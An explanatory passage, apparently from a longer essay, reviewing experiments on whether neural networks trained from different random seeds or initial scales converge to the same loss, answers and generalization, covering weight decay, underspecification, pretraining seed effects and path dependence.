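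They define the initialization memory of a recipe as follows. For each scale, average the final networks' test accuracy over the seeds. The memory is the highest of these averages minus the lowest:

memory = max<sub>*σ*</sub> (mean accuracy at scale *σ*) − min<sub>*σ*</sub> (mean accuracy at scale *σ*)

Each run's "final" network comes from the epoch with the lowest loss on a separate set of validation photographs. Changing the scale of the starting weights changes their distance from zero, which changing the seed hardly does, so this is a harder test of plasticity than rerunning a recipe. But the measure covers only average accuracy, so a recipe could have no initialization memory and still produce networks that make different mistakes.

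With plain SGD, a batch size of 128 and a small step size of 0.001, the networks classified over 99.5% of the training photographs correctly at every scale of starting weights. But their test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 67.5% at the conventional scale of 1 and 58.6% at the largest.

Accuracy differed far less between seeds at the same scale. At each of five scales between 0.1 and 2.5, the standard deviation across the ten seeds was 0.7 points or less. The variation between seeds was a poor guide here to the effect of a larger change in the starting point. Someone who compared only those seeds would have wrongly concluded that training reached the same accuracy from any starting point.

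More training didn't help. Das and colleagues continued the low-step-size SGD runs to 5,000 epochs, and the spread at batch size 128 stayed at about 26 points. They used only one seed for this test, but the result was similar at batch size 16, where the spread was 21.9 points after 5,000 epochs and 22.8 after 300. Changing the recipe had a much larger effect:

| Recipe (batch size 128) | Initialization memory, in percentage points |
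|---|---|
| SGD, step size 0.001 | 26.5 |
| SGD, step size 0.01 | 23.8 |
| SGD, step size 0.1 | 8.1 |
| SGD, step size 0.01, weight decay 0.001 | 17.4 |
| SGD, step size 0.01, weight decay 0.005 | 0.9 |
| SGD, step size 0.01, weight decay 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Adam, step size 0.001 | 4.3 |
| Well-tuned SGD | 0.0 |

Adam is an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight based on recent gradients. It had no weight decay in these runs, so decay can't explain its small spread. The result also doesn't depend much on the choice of epoch. After all 300 epochs, the validation accuracies at the smallest and largest scales still differed by about 24 points under SGD and by 2 under Adam.

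The well-tuned SGD recipe combined a step size of 0.1, momentum (a running average of past gradients), weight decay of 0.0005, and random flips and crops of the training photographs. It reached 94.2% test accuracy from both extremes of scale, the best result in the study. Das and colleagues didn't test it at the scales in between. The flips and crops explain part of this agreement between the extremes, since adding them to the low-step-size recipe reduced its spread from 26.5 points to 18.9. At batch size 16, the tuned recipe was unstable, and some runs nearly broke down in the first epoch.

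In deeper networks, runs at different scales no longer fit even the training data equally well. With low-step-size SGD and batch size 128, a 56-layer ResNet classified only about 61% of the training photographs correctly at the largest scale, compared with about 82% at the smallest. So this recipe wasn't plastic with respect to fitting the data, at least within 300 epochs.

### How long forgetting takes

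The weight-decay example explains much of the table. After time *t*, a fraction *e*^(−*λt*) of the start remains, so its influence depends on the product of *λ*, the step size and the number of steps. In the example, 46 time units at *λ* = 0.1 made this product 4.6 and left 1% of the initial difference. Das and colleagues estimate that for SGD with a step size of 0.01, the product was 0.94 with a decay of 0.001 and 4.7 with a decay of 0.005. The weaker decay left a spread of 17.4 points, and the stronger left less than one. The estimate is rough because it ignores the gradual reduction of the step size during training, which about halves both products. Accuracy also need not change in proportion to what remains of the starting weights. Still, the start lost most of its influence at about the point the example would suggest.

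Why do larger steps help when there is no weight decay? In the network that computes *abx*, gradient descent with extremely small steps leaves *a*² − *b*² unchanged. The run from (3, 0.5) starts with a value of 8.75 and ends at (3.03, 0.66) with the same value. A step of finite size *η* multiplies it by

1 − *η*²*g*²

where *g* is the slope of the loss with respect to the product *ab*. At the start of this run *g* is −1, so a step of 0.1 removes 1% of the difference and a step of 0.001 removes only one part in a million. Once the network fits the data, *g* is zero and nothing more disappears.

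Small batches can keep this process going, because an individual batch may still have a slope when the slope over all the data is zero. Das and colleagues estimate the effect of this batch noise by adding up the squared step sizes and dividing by the batch size. For SGD with a low step size and a batch size of 128, the estimate was about 0.0007 after 300 epochs and 0.012 after 5,000. At that rate it would take some 400,000 epochs to reach 1. SGD with a step size of 0.01 and a batch size of 16 reached 4.7 within 300 epochs, and its spread was down to 9.7 points.

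Adam can work faster because it rescales the steps for *a* and *b* separately. The two updates no longer cancel in *a*² − *b*², so this difference can change in proportion to the step size rather than its square. But Adam doesn't always remove the effect of the start either. In a simulation of the two-weight network with a target product of 1, the weights started at (1, 6), where *a*² − *b*² is −35. Adam with the full data only brought the difference to about −27, because the gradient vanished once the product reached 1. With noisy batches, both Adam and plain SGD brought it to nearly zero.

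Das and colleagues proved their results about these rates only for linear networks like this one, and they offer the results as a guide for the ResNets. When they plotted the ResNets' sensitivity to the initial scale against these accumulated totals instead of epochs, the curves for different batch sizes roughly lined up.

Developers usually train language models with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) shows that the weights at any point are a weighted average of the initial weights and all the updates since. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (2024) derives the time scale over which the initial weights' share shrinks, roughly 1/(*ηλ*) steps, where *η* is the step size and *λ* is the decay strength. The decay strength is typically 0.1, according to *Straight to Zero* (2025). With a constant step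 size of 0.0003, the time scale would be about 33,000 steps, and after 100,000 steps the initial weights would make up only 5% of the average.

Even when training removes nearly all of the initial weight values, some of their effects may remain, because each update depends on the weights at the time. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) finds that a language model's random initial weights bias it toward some words or word fragments, and that these biases can be used to identify the model's seed at any later stage of training.

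The differences between versions of gradient descent matter for the argument about goal-directedness. The purest version, with tiny steps, the full data and no weight decay, follows the slope of the loss most closely and retains the most from its starting point. Agreement beyond the training data came from changes to this version, such as larger steps, noise, rescaling and weight decay. A defender could object that weight decay is another term in the loss, so gradient descent still brings the runs together. That is a fair description of the regression example, but the runs meet there because the new loss has a single lowest point, which many other methods of lowering the loss would also reach. In this sense, plasticity is a property of the whole training recipe, not of gradient descent itself.

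## Reaching the same loss and the same answers on familiar data

Two runs can end up the same in four ways, and equal loss is the easiest to reach because a large enough network can fit its training data from almost any random start.

### Why random starts can fit the data

Let *e* be the list of a network's errors on its training examples, with one number per example. Under squared error and very small steps, gradient descent changes the errors at the rate

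d*e*/d*t* = −*Ke*

apart from a constant factor. The matrix *K* is the same tangent kernel as in the formula for very wide networks, computed for the training inputs at the current weights. Training can stall with errors left over only if *Ke* is zero, which means that the corrections for different examples cancel out exactly. With far more weights than examples, a random start almost never produces such a cancellation. In very wide networks *K* also hardly changes during training, so the errors shrink all the way to zero. The two-weight network that computes *abx* has a single example, and its *K* is *a*² + *b*². This equals 2 at the start (1, 1), where training works, and 0 at (0, 0), where it never gets going.

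Ordinary networks behave much as this theory suggests. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, trained four standard image classifiers on each of four collections of photographs. Networks trained with plain SGD from random starts classified all the training photographs correctly in nearly all of the sixteen combinations. But networks like these can also memorize randomly assigned labels about as quickly. Two runs that both reach zero training loss may therefore have little else in common, which makes scores on held-out data more informative.

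### How far ordinary runs differ

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared fifty language models from the Pythia family, ten for each of five sizes between 14 million and 410 million weights. These are small models by current standards. Each run took 143,000 steps through a collection of about 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words).

Within each size, the finished models generally got similar scores on benchmark questions. Van der Wal and colleagues took the four benchmarks on which every model beat chance and flagged any run more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. This test can identify unusual runs, but it doesn't show how much runs of the same size normally vary. It flagged only seeds 3 and 4 of the ten runs at the largest size, which were also the only runs with sudden spikes in training loss. Training itself had produced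 these disturbances, and neither run had fully recovered by the end. Statistics of their weights had become unusual long before their scores fell.

In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) repeated a larger run with three seeds. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on 21 billion tokens from Marin, a data mixture that is mostly web text. They averaged each score over six checkpoints from the second half of training.

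| Score (%) | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten benchmarks | 54.3 | 54.0 | 54.5 | 0.5 |
| Grammar test, overall | 79.7 | 80.2 | 81.3 | 1.6 |
| Grammar test, quantifiers | 77.8 | 72.4 | 79.3 | 6.9 |
| Grammar test, words like "ever" | 58.5 | 66.1 | 66.5 | 8.0 |

The grammar test measures whether the model assigns a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a slightly altered, incorrect one. The last two rows cover individual parts of this test, where the runs differ more than ten times as much as in the first row. Averaging over many tests cancels out much of the variation, and averaging over every token, as the loss does, cancels out even more. The runs agree closely in loss partly because loss is such a coarse measure.

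### Abilities that only some runs acquire

Two runs can have similar average scores even though one has an ability that the other lacks entirely. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for such abilities in Pythia models of the same five sizes, with ten seeds per size. In one task, the model sees a string of tokens, then the same string again without its last token, and has to supply that token. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, depending on the seed. At 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten runs at each size learned it, but at different points in training. Even at the largest size, only seven of the ten runs could do it for every string in a wider set.

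The ability appears suddenly, when several attention heads, the parts of the network that select which earlier tokens to use, start selecting the right ones. When Baherwani and colleagues imposed the attention patterns from just after this change on the network from just before it, most of the ability appeared immediately.

They also trained small networks on an artificial task that shows why a run can miss an ability. The input was 16 binary digits, and each output digit depended on whether a particular subset of them had an odd or even sum. With eight digits in each subset, a network made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When they biased its attention towards the relevant digits, it learned the task in under 1,000. The network was evidently capable of the solution, but gradient descent from a random start didn't find it in the time available. The argument about *K* applies only to networks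 large enough for their data, and it doesn't cover how long fitting will take.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that scores can fall into two clusters. They made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a trained language model with half a billion weights, and replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of each with random weights, using a different seed each time. They then trained each copy further on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored nearly zero on a test of similar questions because they didn't produce answers in the right format. At 10%, some copies still scored nearly zero, while others formed a separate cluster at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or higher.

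Scoring answers as right or wrong can create an artificial gap between clusters in accuracy. But Zhao and colleagues also found two clusters in the models' loss on the test questions, so at least in this case the runs didn't reach the same loss. A model three times as large had only one cluster at 10%. These copies shared all their starting weights outside two layers, which makes the split more striking than one between unrelated starts, though their extra training was also much shorter than a full run.

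Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular purpose, can also give very different results from one seed to the next. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) reports three runs that trained a language model to reason in Greek, differing only in the seed. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a Greek benchmark. The second run failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, yet all three wrote their reasoning in Greek. The 7.7-point difference between the best and worst runs was larger than every effect of data or recipe that the researchers had measured, and they had spent several weeks interpreting those effects before they tried changing the seed.

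The spread is often even wider in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from the results of its own actions. An early difference between two runs changes what each network does, and therefore what data it learns from next. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, trained a simulated running robot with ten seeds and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed enough to look like the results of two different algorithms.

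### Seeds as a narrow sample of starting points

When runs agree across seeds, how strongly this supports plasticity depends on how varied the starting points were. Suppose a network has 100 million weights, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The vector of starting weights then has a length of about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Any two such vectors are at right angles to within about a hundredth of a degree, and the distance between them is about 14,142, with a standard deviation of about 1.

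The starts are therefore very far apart in one sense, but almost identical in any property that depends on many weights at once. For example, 15.87% of the weights exceed 1 in practically every draw, with a typical deviation of 0.004 percentage points. Real recipes use a different spread for each layer, but the same holds within any large layer. Changing the seed is a bit like testing a torpedo from every direction, but always from the same distance and in the same calm water. Starts that differ systematically are a harder test, as the experiments on the scale of the starting weights showed.

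Liu and colleagues created starting weights that were meant to make training go wrong. They copied the training photographs, blanked out some of the pixels, gave every copy a random label, and trained a network until it had memorized the copies and their labels. They then started training from these weights on the correct labels. In the table, ResNet-18 is an 18-layer network related to the image classifiers that Das and colleagues used, and the test photographs again come from CIFAR-10.

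| Training method | Test accuracy from a random start (%) | Test accuracy from a misleading start (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8 | 56.0 |
| SGD with weight decay | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| SGD with random flips and crops | 93.4 | 89.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 89.2 | 89.0 |
| SGD with all three | 95.3 | 95.3 |

In every row, the networks from both kinds of start classified nearly all the training photographs correctly. Plain SGD therefore fit the data even from the start designed to mislead it, but the networks it produced from the two starts differed by 29 points in accuracy on new photographs of the same kind. From the misleading start, plain SGD moved the weights by only about a fifth of their final length, compared with nearly their full length from a random start. It changed the weights just enough to fit the correct labels, much as gradient descent in linear regression ends at the solution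 nearest its starting point.

Momentum alone closed the gap almost completely. With the setting Liu and colleagues used, a constant gradient moves the weights about ten times as far as it would without momentum, so momentum probably helped the same way larger steps do.

Noise can also move a network away from a bad solution if it continues after the network has fitted the data. When every training example has zero loss, the gradient is zero for every batch, so ordinary SGD stays where it is. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) reports a test of a version of SGD that keeps changing the labels at random. The test began from a starting point like those Liu and colleagues built, where the network had zero training loss but only 48% test accuracy. Training with the noisy labels brought test accuracy to within one percentage point of what ordinary SGD reaches from a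 random start.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested language models from milder starting points than memorized nonsense, which nobody would use in a real run. Before the main training, they trained the 3-billion-weight model for 500 steps on strings of nested and overlapping brackets. This raised the final ten-benchmark average by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points for the three seeds, over three times the difference between seeds. In single runs that continued to 100 billion tokens, the model that began with brackets was still 1.2 points ahead. The extra steps can't explain the gain, since 500 additional steps on ordinary text made little difference. Another warm-up task, deleting repeated items from a list, lowered the average by 7.8 points, although that figure varied widely between checkpoints. So at this model size, the three seeds gave similar results, but the starting point still affected performance.

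The spread between seeds doesn't depend on the starting weights being far apart. Jordan (2023) reports in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* that earlier researchers changed a single bit in a network's starting weights, and the two resulting networks disagreed as much as networks from different seeds. Jordan repeated the experiment and got the same result, though it depended on how long training lasted. Gradient descent corrects the effect of such a small change on the loss, but the effect on individual answers grows until it is as large as that of a new seed. In those recipes, training was therefore persistent with respect to loss but not with respect to answers.

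### Disagreement on individual examples

To study these disagreements, Jordan trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 60,000 different random seeds. After 64 passes through the data, the networks averaged 94.42% accuracy on the 10,000 test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

To check whether some seeds really were better than others, Jordan split the test photographs in half. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, so their success was almost entirely luck.

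This happens because each photograph has its own error rate across runs, and knowing a run's result on one photograph barely helps predict its results on the others. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one test photograph correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% actually did.

If *ε*ᵢ is the share of runs that get photograph *i* wrong, and there are *n* photographs, independence implies that the variance of test accuracy between runs is

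(1/*n*²) Σ *ε*ᵢ(1 − *ε*ᵢ)

For CIFAR-10 this gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. The small excess is a sign of real differences in quality between runs. Jordan subtracts the first variance from the second to estimate how much accuracy would vary on an unlimited supply of similar photographs, and gets a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. After four passes through the data, that standard deviation was 0.52 points, so further training had made the runs much more equal in quality.

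The same figures show how often two runs disagree. The chance that exactly one of two runs is right about photograph *i* is 2*ε*ᵢ(1 − *ε*ᵢ), which averages 4.2% over the test set. The middle column below is calculated from this average and the average accuracy. The last column shows the results if each network made the same number of mistakes, but on randomly chosen photographs.

| Result for 10,000 test photographs | Two runs from different seeds | Mistakes scattered at random |
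|---|---|---|
| Both right | about 9,230 | about 8,920 |
| Exactly one right | about 420 | about 1,050 |
| Both wrong | about 350 | about 30 |

The two runs share more than ten times as many mistakes as chance would produce, so their answers agree more than their accuracy requires. But on about 420 photographs, one run is right and the other is wrong. Each run gets roughly half of these right, so their total scores typically differ by only about 20 photographs.

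Jordan attributes the size of this variation to calibration, which means that if 30% of runs call each photograph in some group a cat, about 30% of the group are cats. With two classes, this makes the average chance that two runs disagree equal to their error rate, and the variance of test accuracy is about the error rate divided by twice the number of test photographs. At an error rate of 5% on 10,000 photographs, the standard deviation would be 0.16 points even if every run were equally good. A linear classifier with weight decay, whose runs all end at the same point, varied by less than 0.01 points.

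Some training recipes produce runs that differ in quality. Jordan fine-tuned two versions of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger, whose training was unstable. True accuracy also varies more between runs when the test photographs differ systematically from the training photographs.

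Disagreement between runs is useful in ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks trained from different seeds. Combining them helps only if the networks make different mistakes. In one of Jordan's experiments, the individual networks averaged 87.5% accuracy, but a large ensemble reached 91.2%. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) explained in *Deep Ensembles* that the method works so well because runs from different seeds find distinct solutions, with nearly equal loss but different predictions. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), five networks is a common choice, and adding more brings diminishing returns.

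Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, found that networks trained from different seeds learn to classify the examples in a data set in much the same order. This is compatible with Jordan's findings, because nearly all runs learn the easy photographs early and disagree mostly about the hard ones. Jordan's results suggest that runs with the same training recipe share the same probability of getting each photograph right, while the seed determines the individual outcomes. Hacohen and colleagues also constructed artificial data sets on which the shared order disappeared, so it depends on the data as well as on the training method.

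### Growing less alike while the loss falls

For language models, one can compare the probabilities that two runs assign to every possible next token, which is more precise than comparing their final choices. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, define the convergence of a recipe in a given context *s* as

conv(*s*) = −E[ Σ *p*(*w* | *s*) log ( *p*(*w* | *s*) / *q*(*w* | *s*) ) ]

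Here *p* and *q* are the probabilities from two runs with different seeds, the sum covers every possible next token *w*, and E is the average over pairs of runs. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two runs give identical probabilities and positive otherwise. Convergence is therefore at most zero, and a higher value means the runs are more alike. If one run gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives each 0.5, the divergence of the second from the first is 0.53 bits.

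Fehlauer and colleagues applied this measure to the five sizes of PolyPythias models, using five of the ten seeds and 4,662 tokens of held-out text. They compared checkpoints from the start of training to step 128,000 and found four phases.

| Phase | Steps | What the models predict | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Every token is about equally likely | Hardly changes |
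| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Tokens according to how common they are | Rises steeply |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Tokens that begin to depend on the context | Falls steeply |
| Slow reconvergence | From 2,000 | Tokens that depend more on distant context | Rises slowly in larger models |

Every run's loss falls throughout, including during the third phase, when the runs become less like each other. In a simple example of how this can happen, there are two contexts, each with two possible next words. In each context, the right word always comes next, but it is uncommon in text overall. Two runs that have learned only how common the words are give the right word a probability of 0.1 in both contexts. Each run then learns a different context and raises the right word's probability there to 0.9. Later, each run learns the other context too.

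| Stage | Loss of each run, in bits | KL divergence between the runs, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Both know only how common the words are | 3.32 | 0 |
| Each has learned a different context | 1.74 | 2.54 |
| Both have learned both contexts | 0.15 | 0 |

Runs that fit the data perfectly would have to agree, since they would all give the true probabilities. Runs that fit it imperfectly can improve in different ways. Gradient descent makes steady progress throughout if the goal of training is low loss, but between steps 256 and 2,000 it moves away from the goal if that goal is a shared set of answers.

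van der Wal and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in the models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. On questions with four equally popular answers, a kappa of 0.5 would mean that two runs choose the same one 62.5% of the time. The researchers suspect that the early peak arose because all the models began by picking the same wrong default answer. If so, the runs were most alike when they knew very little.

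In the slow final phase, runs of larger models reconverge faster, while runs of the smallest models hardly reconverge and end up about as different from one another as they were before training. The result for the largest size may understate its convergence, because the five seeds that Fehlauer and colleagues used included seed 3, one of the two runs with loss spikes. They found similar phases on a grammar test, and the last two phases in another family of language models. But they caution that the rising step size early in training may have affected the pattern. The step size also shrinks during most of the final phase, and smaller steps could bring runs closer together by reducing the noise in their weights.

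Even in the larger models, agreement between runs varies by token. It is highest on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", and lower on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, runs end up less alike than they were at initialization, when they gave every token about the same probability. Rare tokens contribute little to the average loss, and the data contain few examples of them, so runs can differ widely on them and still finish with nearly the same loss.

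## Giving the same answers on new kinds of input

If one training run of a language model does 10 bits worse than another on a kind of token that makes up one in a million, this raises its average loss by only 0.00001 bits. If that kind of token never appears in the data, the average loss doesn't depend at all on how the networks would handle it.

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) gives an example that he credits to Ajeya Cotra. A network learns to sort figures into two classes. In the training data, one class contains only blue figures of one shape, and the other contains only red figures of another shape. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape both give zero loss, even on held-out figures. But if someone swaps the colours, the two rules give opposite answers on every figure.

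According to Hubinger, networks always learn the colour rule here. If so, the runs agree on the new figures even though the loss doesn't favour either rule. Something else they share, such as the architecture or the way gradient descent works, must make colour easier to learn. When two rules have equal loss, only experiments can show whether runs will agree on new kinds of input.

### Early demonstrations

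McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies all started with the same BERT weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of a small classifier on top. On held-out examples like the training data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

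McCoy and colleagues then used a test called HANS, which contains sentence pairs on which shallow rules fail. One such rule is that a sentence follows from another if the other contains all its words. This rule can work well on ordinary data, but it gives the wrong answer for every kind of pair in the table, because the second sentence never follows from the first. Guessing would score 50%.

| Example of the kind of pair | Worst run (%) | Best run (%) | Average (%) |
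|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0 | 66 | 19 |
| The guard near the singer saw the boys. / The boys saw the singer. | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| The guard called the singer who the boys met. / The singer called the boys. | 9 | 67 | 33 |
| The boys saw the guard and the singer. / The guard saw the singer. | 12 | 72 | 45 |
| The guard was helped by the singer. / The guard helped the singer. | 0 | 4 | 1 |

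The runs' accuracy across all five kinds together ranged from 5% to 55%. The runs agree closely in the last row, but they are nearly always wrong there. Runs can therefore converge on a rule that nobody intended, and agreement between seeds is not evidence that training has worked. The runs were also fairly consistent on the other five main categories of HANS, so the seed strongly affected only some generalizations.

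McCoy and colleagues suspect that the loss surface has many low points that gradient descent could equally well reach, so small chance differences determine where a run ends up. They contrast this with children, who hear very different sentences but learn much the same grammar. If that is right, language learning in children is more plastic, in the philosophers' sense, than the fine-tuning of BERT.

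D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training recipe is underspecified if it could return many different predictors that do about equally well on held-out data like the training data. They distinguish this from a structural failure, where the best predictor for the training data is wrong for the intended use. For example, one network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Identically trained networks should all share a structural defect, whereas underspecification makes them differ.

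In one test, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the seed. Average accuracy on ordinary held-out photographs was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points between runs. On heavily pixelated copies of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Changes in brightness had a much smaller effect, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. A run's score on the ordinary photographs was of little or no use in predicting its score on the altered ones.

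The researchers also used ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. Accuracy on these photographs varied between runs by more than random mistakes would explain, so some runs really were better than others. On the ordinary photographs, the variation was about what chance would produce, much as Jordan found for CIFAR-10.

D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of the networks gave almost equally well-calibrated probabilities for photographs from the four types of camera in the training data, but their calibration differed markedly for photographs from a fifth type.

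### The pretraining lottery

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, looked for the source of such differences in an artificial world small enough for hundreds of training runs. They used small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In pretraining, the main phase of training, the networks learned from seven kinds of statement about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements identified each city only by a code and never gave its coordinates, so a network could learn the map only from the relations between cities.

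Yang and Park pretrained 278 networks that differed only in seed. They then fine-tuned each one on a new task, giving the angle between the line joining two cities and the line joining two others. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. Yang and Park tested generalization on examples that mixed the two groups, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 10 degrees.

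The networks' final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other. After fine-tuning, the median network answered 89% of the familiar kind of question correctly. On the mixed questions, the networks' best accuracies ranged from 7% to 50%.

The bottom of this range is close to chance, which is 0.06, and a network that always gave the most common angle would score 0.10. Yang and Park count only scores above 0.205 as generalization, and 216 of the 278 runs fell short of that, so most runs were alike in failing to generalize. Only 15 runs reached 0.30. Loss was a poor way to identify them, since only two were among the 27 runs with the lowest loss.

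Fine-tuning has a seed of its own, which fixes the order of its examples. To compare the two sources of variation, Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained networks with fourteen seeds each. The pretraining seed explained 89.9% of the variance in generalization. They had picked those seven to range from the best to the worst, however, which inflates the figure. With 43 pretraining seeds chosen at random and ten fine-tuning seeds for each, the share was 73.6%. It is calculated as

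share = *σ*<sub>p</sub>² / (*σ*<sub>p</sub>² + *σ*<sub>f</sub>²)

where *σ*<sub>p</sub> is the standard deviation between pretraining seeds, about 0.036, and *σ*<sub>f</sub> is the standard deviation between fine-tuning seeds, about 0.021.

To separate the effects of starting weights and data order, Yang and Park took ten seeds and pretrained a network for each of the 90 ways of combining one seed's starting weights with another's data order. A seed's original score did not predict how its starting weights did with other data orders (correlation −0.12) or how its data order did with other starting weights (0.02), so no starting weights in this sample were good regardless of data order. The best new combination scored 0.36, although its two seeds had originally scored only 0.30 and 0.25.

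Yang and Park suspected that the successful runs had formed a better internal map of the cities. To test this, they continued training two poor networks on the pretraining data with an extra penalty,

‖*h*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)‖²

where *h*(*x*) is the poor network's activity after its fifth layer and *g*(*x*) is the good network's activity for the same input. They kept the penalty on during fine-tuning. For comparison, they also trained the poor networks to match the good network's outputs.

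| Treatment | Generalization, first poor network | Generalization, second poor network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.096 | 0.075 |
| Copying the good network's outputs | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Copying its outputs, with five times the weight | 0.110 | 0.104 |
| Copying its representation | 0.280 | 0.271 |

Before copying, each poor network's top prediction for the next character already matched the good network's 81% of the time. Copying the good network's outputs raised this to 83% or 84% but did not improve generalization. Gradient descent had brought these networks to nearly the same loss and largely the same answers on familiar data, but their internal maps differed in ways that affected their performance on a later task.

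The copied map had to be held in place by a penalty during fine-tuning. When Yang and Park removed the penalty beforehand, one network's score rose to 0.20 and fell back to 0.13, and the other's reached only 0.10. It also isn't clear what makes a map good. In a separate version of the experiment, giving the networks the true coordinates throughout training raised generalization from 0.17 to 0.90, while shuffled coordinates didn't help. But simple geometric measurements of the maps that networks formed on their own barely predicted how well those networks generalized.

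Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment with two sizes of Pythia, using the ten public seeds of each. They invented 400 people and taught the models which city each person lives in and which country each city is in. They also showed the models questions about the country for 240 of the people. They then tested the models on the countries of the other 160, which required combining two facts.

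After ordinary fine-tuning, models trained from different seeds scored from 0.21 to 0.32 at 160 million weights and from 0.30 to 0.54 at 410 million. Copying a strong model's representation into the weakest of the smaller models raised its score from 0.222 to 0.403. A control that penalized the model for departing from its own earlier representation gave 0.256. In the larger models, copying from deep layers beat this control in 22 of 24 settings, while copying from shallower layers added little or nothing. Copying the outputs raised agreement with the strong model to 92–96%, but the test score stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

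These results make it less likely that the effect is specific to the artificial data about cities, but the facts about people were artificial too, and 410 million weights is small for a language model. The experiment doesn't show how much the largest models vary between runs. Larger models may vary less. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many network sizes, the runs split into a group that could do the longer sums and a group that mostly couldn't. The proportion of successful runs increased with network size.

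### Path dependence

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) discuss such differences in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*. They define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process. Small changes early in training can alter how the final model generalizes if path dependence is high, while training produces much the same model whatever happens along the way if it is low. They divide path dependence into several properties that could vary separately, four of which bear directly on convergence.

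The simplest measure is variance across runs, meaning how much the final models differ when only the random seed changes. In the BERT and city experiments, the models varied a lot on new kinds of input but little in their average performance on familiar ones.

If runs differ, they may be spread along a continuum or fall into distinct clusters. The networks that learned addition formed clusters. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that also divided the 100 BERT models into two groups, one that used syntax and one that treated a sentence more like a bag of words.

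Hebbar and Hubinger also ask whether clusters are stable. If a cluster is stable, the effect of a small push towards the other solution would fade as training continued, but a large enough push would move the model to the other solution permanently. This is what philosophers call persistence, except that there are two possible end states instead of one. The poor network that rose to 0.20 and then fell back behaved a little like a model recovering from a small push, although the push came between pretraining and fine-tuning.

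The last of the four properties is how well a half-trained model predicts the finished one. Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of their runs from the point where each first reached the same held-out loss. The resulting scores correlated at 0.84 with those from the finished networks. Some runs needed only about a third of their pretraining to reach that loss, but others needed all of it, so the correlation somewhat overstates how early the outcome could be known. A check halfway through can also miss an ability that is about to appear suddenly, as Baherwani and colleagues observed in the Pythia models.

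High and low path dependence each have advantages for anyone who wants to check or steer a model's goals. With high path dependence, developers could examine a model while it is still simple enough to understand, and expect what they find to last. A little extra training at that stage could also have a lasting effect. But slightly different procedures at two laboratories, or different random seeds at one, might produce models with different goals.

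If path dependence were low, results from one training run would carry over to others. But a late reorganization could undo the effects of an early intervention or make the findings of an early check out of date. To change the outcome, developers would have to change something that also shapes the end of training, such as the data or the architecture.

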